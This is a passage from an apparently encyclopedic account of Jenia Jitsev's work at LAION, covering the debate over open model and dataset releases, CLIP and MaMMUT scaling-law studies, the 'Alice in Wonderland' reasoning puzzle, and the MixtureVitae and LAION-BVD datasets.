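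Finally, someone has to be able to repair the faults that examiners find, and this is the weakest part of the argument. Anyone can copy a published model, and its makers cannot recall the copies. Linux users install repairs because they want a secure computer, but a person who wants a model for a harmful purpose will keep the old version. The dataset LAION-5B raised the same problem. People had downloaded it thousands of times by April 2023, and when LAION withdrew it, LAION could only urge them to delete or clean their copies. It later offered a safe way to clean an old copy, by comparing it with Re-LAION-5B and removing whatever is missing from the new version. The comparison does not expose the few illegal links, because they are hidden among tens of millions of harmless ones. But it only works for people who choose to use it. The company Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face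 in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), which closed one source but left existing copies untouched.

Permanence also has advantages. A company can change a closed model without telling its users, which prevents scientists from repeating their experiments on it, while experiments on an open model remain repeatable. Besides, being unable to recall a model matters only if it enables serious harm that people could not do as easily without it. The dispute is therefore about when models become that dangerous. In *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, an interview with a policy researcher, the host of the podcast Hear This Idea asked when, if ever, the downsides of release seriously outweigh the benefits, and whether anyone can see that change coming in time.

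LAION concedes part of the objection in its proposals. Its petition called for secure laboratories for high-risk work, and its open letter called for testing the riskiest systems in an isolated environment. Both relied on "broad scientific consensus" to identify the danger, and neither explained who would then block a release. A released model cannot be recalled, so that decision has to come before publication. The argument makes a good case for giving independent researchers full access to models and data, but a weaker one for publishing very capable models before such tests. LAION has become slightly more cautious. People who want Re-LAION-5B must state their affiliation and agree to research use, although its licence allows them to pass copies on.

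### Jitsev in his own name

Jitsev's own statements are narrower than LAION's. In the Helmholtz interview, he objected that companies did not publish their results in a form other scientists could reproduce. He also called this a safety issue, "as nobody can check independently how the model was created" and on which data.

In April 2023, Jitsev told the technology site heise that even machines like JUWELS were too small compared with those of the industrial laboratories, as Hahn reported in *Open-source AI*. He thought it absolutely necessary to build large enough supercomputers with public money, as the only way to keep research independent and transparent. In the same article, Schuhmann argued that enough was known to replicate GPT-4 and sketched how OpenAI had probably built it. Jitsev corrected him, saying that Schuhmann had conflated two separate techniques. He said it was fairly certain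 that OpenAI had used one of them and that everything else was speculation.

Both interviews predate the Stanford report, and in neither did he discuss what to do if a released model proves harmful. LAION replied to Stanford as a group. Little is on record from 2025 and 2026 of Jitsev's own views on openness, safety or public computing. The recent entries under his name in LAION's *News & releases* announce open audio and video datasets.

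## Research on scaling and on testing AI models

Jitsev ended his 2021 study of transfer learning by expressing hope for scaling laws. Researchers had already found some, but mostly with private data and models, or for text or images alone. With LAION's public datasets, Jitsev and his colleagues could look for scaling laws in CLIP and publish everything others needed to check the results.

### How CLIP learns

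CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which produce the lists of numbers that LAION's filter compared. Training adjusts both networks until an image and its own caption have similar lists. At every step, the program takes a batch of N image-caption pairs and computes the similarity s of each image with each caption. The loss for image i is

L_i = −log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / (exp(s_i1/τ) + … + exp(s_iN/τ)) ]

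where s_ii is the image's similarity to its own caption and τ sets how much small differences count. The fraction in brackets is the probability that the model gives to the right caption. In a hypothetical batch of three, suppose that the scores divided by τ are 4 for the right caption and 2 and 1 for the others. The right caption then has a probability of 84%, and the loss is 0.17. If the right caption scores 2 and a wrong one 4, the probability is 11% and the loss 2.17. The program does the same for each caption against all the images.

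The other captions in the batch serve as the wrong answers, so nobody has to label anything. A larger batch makes the task harder but also takes more memory. A full table of scores for 32,768 pairs takes 4 gigabytes on every GPU. If each GPU computes only the scores that involve its own 256 pairs, it needs only 64 megabytes.

A trained CLIP model can classify pictures zero-shot. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and the model picks the description most similar to the picture. For retrieval, the model ranks a collection of pictures by their similarity to one caption.

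### The first scaling laws on open data

For *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues trained 29 CLIP models with the open-source program OpenCLIP. The models had between 150 million and 1.4 billion weights. Each trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION's datasets and processed 3, 13 or 34 billion pairs, counting repeats. The runs took about 1.06 million GPU-hours on JUWELS Booster and a Stability AI machine. Midway through training, the larger models became unstable, with sudden jumps in the loss. A number format with a wider range helped, but lower learning rates and changes to the architecture did not.

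The researchers sorted the models by the computing power spent on them and took the best model at each level. They then fitted a power law,

E = βC^α

where E is the error rate on a test, C is the computing power spent on training, and β and α are constants. Taking logarithms gives log E = log β + α log C, a straight line with slope α. For zero-shot classification on ImageNet, the slope was −0.11. Ten times the computing power therefore multiplies the error by 10^(−0.11), or 0.78, a reduction of 22%. A model with an error of 30% would improve to about 23%. Halving the error would take about 545 times the computing power, since 545^(−0.11) is 0.5.

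OpenAI had released CLIP models trained on its private data, so Cherti and colleagues could fit a line to those as well. The percentages in the table follow from the fitted exponents. In the retrieval tests, an error means the right picture is not among the top five.

| Test | Exponent, LAION data | Exponent, OpenAI data | Error cut from tenfold computing: LAION | Error cut from tenfold computing: OpenAI |
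|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | −0.11 | −0.16 | 22% | 31% |
| Harder variants of ImageNet | −0.13 | −0.24 | 26% | 42% |
| Retrieval, MS-COCO | −0.08 | −0.05 | 17% | 11% |
| Retrieval, Flickr30K | −0.19 | −0.10 | 35% | 21% |

OpenAI's models gain more from scale in classification, while LAION's gain more in retrieval. The researchers attributed this to the training data, because the architectures were identical and the training methods nearly identical. The main remaining difference was batch size, and varying it changed accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points. They suggested that OpenAI had selected data that suited ImageNet, while LAION's filtering by CLIP similarity favoured retrieval. This was a hypothesis, because nobody outside OpenAI could vary the private dataset, and OpenAI's trend line was based on only three models.

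The best model, ViT-H/14, reached 78.0% on ImageNet. The study also showed that testing at a single scale can mislead about whether more data helps. When the smallest model processed 13 billion pairs in total, it scored slightly lower with a dataset of 2 billion pairs than with one of 400 million (62.5% against 63.2%). When it processed 34 billion, it scored higher with the larger dataset (66.5% against 64.1%).

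### CLIP against MaMMUT

This problem also affects comparisons of training methods. Developers often present a new method as better than CLIP after testing it at one or two sizes, with different data and different amounts of computing power. In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, Jitsev and his colleagues compared whole scaling curves instead. They mainly compared CLIP with MaMMUT, a method from Google researchers. MaMMUT learns to match images with captions as CLIP does, but its text network also learns to write the caption word by word from the image. Its loss is the sum of the two tasks' losses.

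The team used 15 model configurations and 11 training lengths, from 1.28 million to 3.07 billion pairs. It repeated the comparison on three open datasets of 1.4 billion pairs each: DataComp, DFN and Re-LAION, the cleaned version of LAION's data. About 30% of the links in the last two were dead. The researchers also tuned the batch size and learning rate for each run, since a badly tuned run would make its method look worse than it is. They extended the formula to

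E(C) = A(C + B)^(−α) + E₀

where E₀ is the error that remains however much computing power one adds, and B flattens the curve at very small budgets, where a model can do little better than guess.

For ImageNet and DataComp, the fitted curves put CLIP's error at 42% and MaMMUT's at 45% at 10^10 GFLOPs (one GFLOP is a billion calculations). At 10^11 both are at about 29.5%, and at 10^12 MaMMUT leads with 20% against 22%. A CLIP model of the second-largest size, L/14, uses 10^11 GFLOPs on about 600 million pairs. The curves crossed between 10^10 and 10^11 GFLOPs on all three datasets, in both classification and retrieval, so a laboratory that ran only small experiments would have chosen CLIP even though MaMMUT does better at larger scales.

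Models trained on DataComp were better at classification than those trained on Re-LAION and about equal at retrieval. The team used the same models and code for both datasets, so this is much stronger evidence for the effect of data than the 2022 comparison with OpenAI. DFN gave the best results on both tasks, but its makers had filtered it with a model fine-tuned on ImageNet and MS-COCO, which may explain part of its lead on those tests. The team found no advantage for SigLIP, a popular variant of CLIP, over standard CLIP when both used the same training data.

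### How well the predictions held

The researchers tested the curves by fitting them to runs below 5 × 10^11 GFLOPs and predicting the ImageNet accuracy of four larger runs. They also tried a formula without the term E₀.

| Model, 3.07 billion pairs | Predicted | Predicted without E₀ | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/14 | 75.9% | 77.7% | 76.6% |
| CLIP H/14 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| MaMMUT L/14 | 77.7% | 79.4% | 78.4% |
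| MaMMUT H/14 | 80.1% | 82.4% | 79.4% |

The full formula was off by at most 0.7 points. The version without E₀, like the power law of 2022, was too optimistic every time, by up to 3 points. These predictions extrapolate only a short distance, since the largest run used less than three times the computing power of the cutoff. When the researchers halved the cutoff, four of six measurements fell outside the 95% confidence intervals, so the intervals are too narrow. They account for uncertainty in the formula's constants, but not for the possibility that the formula has the wrong shape.

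Based on the curves, Jitsev trained a larger model, openMaMMUT-L/14, on 12.8 billion pairs from DataComp, using 1,024 GPUs. It reached 80.3% on ImageNet, below the 82.0% the curve had predicted but above the 79.2% of an earlier CLIP model of the same size, trained on as many pairs from the same dataset. The researchers attributed the shortfall to repetition. The dataset has only 1.4 billion pairs, so the model went through each one about nine times, whereas the prediction assumed fresh data. But the CLIP model repeated its data just as often and fell only 0.4 points short of its predicted 79.6%, so repetition cannot be the whole explanation unless it harms MaMMUT more than CLIP. MaMMUT also needs a fifth more computing power per pair, which accounts for some of its lead over CLIP.

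Both the formula and the supply of data therefore limit extrapolation. Beyond a few billion pairs, researchers would need larger open datasets or a correction for repeated data, and the team had neither. The curves also describe particular tests and training methods, so a better filter or a different image resolution could shift them. Deriving the curves also took about 2.3 million GPU-hours, more than 60 times as many as training openMaMMUT-L/14.

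### The regular collaborators

According to the contribution statements in the two papers, Jitsev led both projects, obtained the computing time, and designed and ran experiments. Mehdi Cherti, who shared the lead in 2025, wrote the software that automatically runs and evaluates the many training jobs, and analysed the results in both studies. Marianna Nezhurina joined for the second paper. She developed most of the curve fitting and worked out the predictions and their uncertainty.

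Romain Beaumont was the first in the group to train the two largest models of 2022. For the 2025 study he contributed tools for downloading and assembling datasets, and he handled the safety filtering of Re-LAION. Ross Wightman of Hugging Face ran training jobs for the 2022 paper and fine-tuned the finished models on ImageNet. Ludwig Schmidt, then at the University of Washington, advised on experimental design and supervised the work with Jitsev. Wightman and Schmidt also co-authored LAION-5B, but not the 2025 study. Schmidt and Jitsev collaborated again on a 2024 paper about the scaling of language models. Its first author, Tomer Porian, then joined the CLIP and MaMMUT comparison and tested a way of deriving the curves with less compute.

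### The "Alice in Wonderland" puzzle

Scaling laws predict scores on standard tests, so they are only as informative as those tests. Jitsev and Nezhurina questioned whether such tests measure reasoning in language models. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) used a puzzle that a schoolchild can solve: "Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

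The researchers made four versions that differ only in the numbers and their order. They gave each version to each model at least 30 times, with three kinds of instruction. One required an answer in a fixed format, another also required the model to think carefully and check its work, and the third allowed only the answer. With 30 trials, the standard error of a success rate p is √(p(1 − p)/30), or at most 9 percentage points, so large differences between versions are not due to chance.

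Averaged over all versions and instructions, GPT-4o was right 65% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43%. GPT-4 and the older Llama 2 70B reached about 30% or more. Most models stayed below 20%, and some, including Command R+, never gave a correct answer. Accuracy varied widely between versions. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost always wrong when she had one brother and four sisters. The usual wrong answer was M, which leaves Alice out. On the hard versions, this answer was so common that a majority vote over many attempts would not have helped. Many models also defended wrong answers with confident but meaningless explanations.

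Nezhurina and colleagues looked for the cause by asking different questions about the same family. Most models could work out how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total. They could therefore read the text, add the numbers, and identify Alice as a girl. Even so, adding the redundant sentence "Alice is female" to the original puzzle raised the average success rate.

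The researchers concluded that standard benchmarks fail to detect serious weaknesses in generalization and basic reasoning. Command R+ scored well on MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, but zero on the puzzle. NuminaMath-7B, which had won an olympiad-level mathematics contest for AI models, also did very badly.

The evidence shows that the models of 2024 were unreliable in a way that a single score does not reveal, but there are several objections to the wider conclusion. The control questions narrow the failure to one step, counting Alice among her brother's sisters. The other puzzles of similar difficulty, about friends or about a brother's brothers, require almost the same step, so they are weak evidence of a general defect. The reported averages also include answers given under an instruction not to show any working, which would make many people do worse too. MMLU mainly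 tests knowledge, and a poor result on a family puzzle does not invalidate a good score in law or medicine. The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "complete reasoning breakdown", but the researchers found sound reasoning behind most of the correct answers from the better models and did not conclude that reasoning was absent.

Later models did much better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024 shortly after the puzzle became public, always solved three of the four versions but did badly on a reworded puzzle about Alice and Bob. The researchers suspected that its training had included the original puzzle. They trained a small Llama model on examples of the puzzle and found the same pattern, which shows that this explanation is possible but does not prove that it is true of Claude.

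The reasoning models that followed work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1-preview solved the original puzzle, the reworded version and a much harder one about cousins almost every time. It was less reliable only on a puzzle about overlapping circles of colleagues, where its success rate ranged from under 60% to over 80% depending on one number. The smaller o1-mini mostly failed the puzzle about cousins. The original puzzle is no longer a useful test of leading models, but its method of asking the same question with different numbers still helps show whether a model has learned a solution or only a familiar example.

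### New datasets for text and video

The scaling studies had shown a need for more open data, and some of Jitsev's recent work has aimed to provide it. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025), with Jitsev as last author, presents a text dataset of 211 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) meant to reduce the risk of copyright lawsuits. It combines public-domain and freely licensed texts with government documents, program code and synthetic text. Not every item has an explicit licence. For some government websites, the researchers relied on the argument that reuse is fair because the texts serve a public purpose.

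To isolate the effect of the data, Nguyen and colleagues trained models of four sizes with identical settings on MixtureVitae and on rival datasets. At the largest size, 1.7 billion weights, MixtureVitae clearly beat the other permissive datasets. Its average score over ten tests was higher than that of FineWeb-Edu, a strong dataset of ordinary web pages, and close to that of DCLM, another web dataset, but below that of the best web dataset. MixtureVitae was particularly strong in mathematics and programming. Little can be concluded about licensing from this, because the dataset contains many worked exercises, including the training questions of GSM8K, one of the mathematics tests in the comparison.

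For *LAION-BVD* (2026), Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues collected 1.3 billion links to videos on YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion. They tried to download 130 million of the videos and obtained 80 million, with a total length of 13.5 million hours. Small AI models captioned 55 million video clips, the sound of 10 million clips and 300 million still frames. People checked 134 of the video captions and found 79% accurate and 2% seriously wrong. Jitsev is one of the last three authors, which usually indicates a supervising role, and Cherti, Beaumont and Schuhmann also took part.

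A video version of CLIP trained on 10 million of the clips scored 62.3 on average, compared with 60.2 for one trained on the same number from InternVid, an earlier and more heavily filtered dataset. The results for still frames again depended on the task. With 300 million examples, a small CLIP model trained on the frames found the right MS-COCO picture 56% of the time, compared with 46% for one trained on Re-LAION. Its accuracy on ImageNet, however, was 24%, compared with 44%. The machine-written captions seem to be the main reason. When the researchers gave DataComp's pictures captions from the same captioning model, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 40% to 23% in a shorter run.

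Unlike LAION-5B, LAION-BVD gives research institutions that accept its terms of use the video files as well as links. Hochlehnert and colleagues added no safety filter when collecting the videos because the platforms already moderate their content. The dataset therefore depends on the platforms' checks, as LAION-5B depended on OpenAI's CLIP.
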